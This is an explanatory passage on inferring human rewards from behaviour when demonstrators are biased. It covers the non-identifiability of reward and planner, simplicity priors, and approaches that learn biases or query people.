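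These gains depend on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the data. For example, the demonstrator who believes that the coin wins 80% of the time therefore plays safe in only 45 of 100 choices. An observer who started with even odds between θ = 1 and θ = −1, and assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, would end up favouring −1 by about 22,000 to 1. An observer who knew about the false belief would favour the true value of 1 by about 7 to 1.

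An approximate model of the demonstrator's bias can still help. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree inferred the reward better than one who assumed noisy rationality. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check the inferred one. This also makes it hard to learn a real person's biases.

### Separating values from biases

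Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot infer a demonstrator's biases and reward together from behaviour alone. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, a single data set is not enough to learn both a reward and a model of behaviour, even if the observer prefers explanations that are jointly simple.

Call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. The observer sees only the behaviour, and several combinations of planner and reward produce it. The demonstrator who plays safe 73.1% of the time might be

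- a soft maximiser with θ = 1,
- a soft minimiser, who tends to choose what they like least, with θ = −1, or
- a creature of habit who plays safe 73.1% of the time and wants nothing.

A second environment might show that the third explanation is correct, if the habit did not adapt. Extra environments resolved the ambiguity due to shaping, but they cannot distinguish the first two explanations, because minimising −r is the same as maximising r in every environment.

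Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the observer measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra lines can turn that description into any of three complete explanations. The reward log π makes the behaviour π soft-optimal, the reward −log π makes a soft minimiser produce the same behaviour, and a planner that ignores the reward can simply repeat it. All three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

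The true explanation has no such advantage. It has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes, and the behaviour does not contain that information, so it may well be longer. The argument does not account for differences of a few lines, so there is no guarantee, but the true explanation might still turn out to be slightly shorter.

Researchers have replied to the argument by supplying the missing information from elsewhere. One approach is to assume that people are roughly rational or have biases of a known kind, which excludes the minimiser from the start. Another is to learn the biases in tasks where the reward is already known, as Shah and colleagues did in 2019. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group also concluded that biases are hard to learn without prior knowledge.

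An observer can also change how the demonstrator chooses. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects some demonstrations without guidance, then asks the person to attend to the features those demonstrations left unclear and collects more. It assumes high rationality for the features it asked about and low rationality for the others. Suppose that, for one feature, the estimated product of attention and weight is 0.2 before the request and 1.5 after it. If the person's attention after the request is 1, the weight is 1.5 and their initial attention was 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13.

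This inference assumes that the person responds to the request by doing more of what they value. A soft minimiser with the opposite reward would produce the same second set of demonstrations and answer any question the same way, since answering is also behaviour. An observer can rule out that possibility only by using prior beliefs about people.
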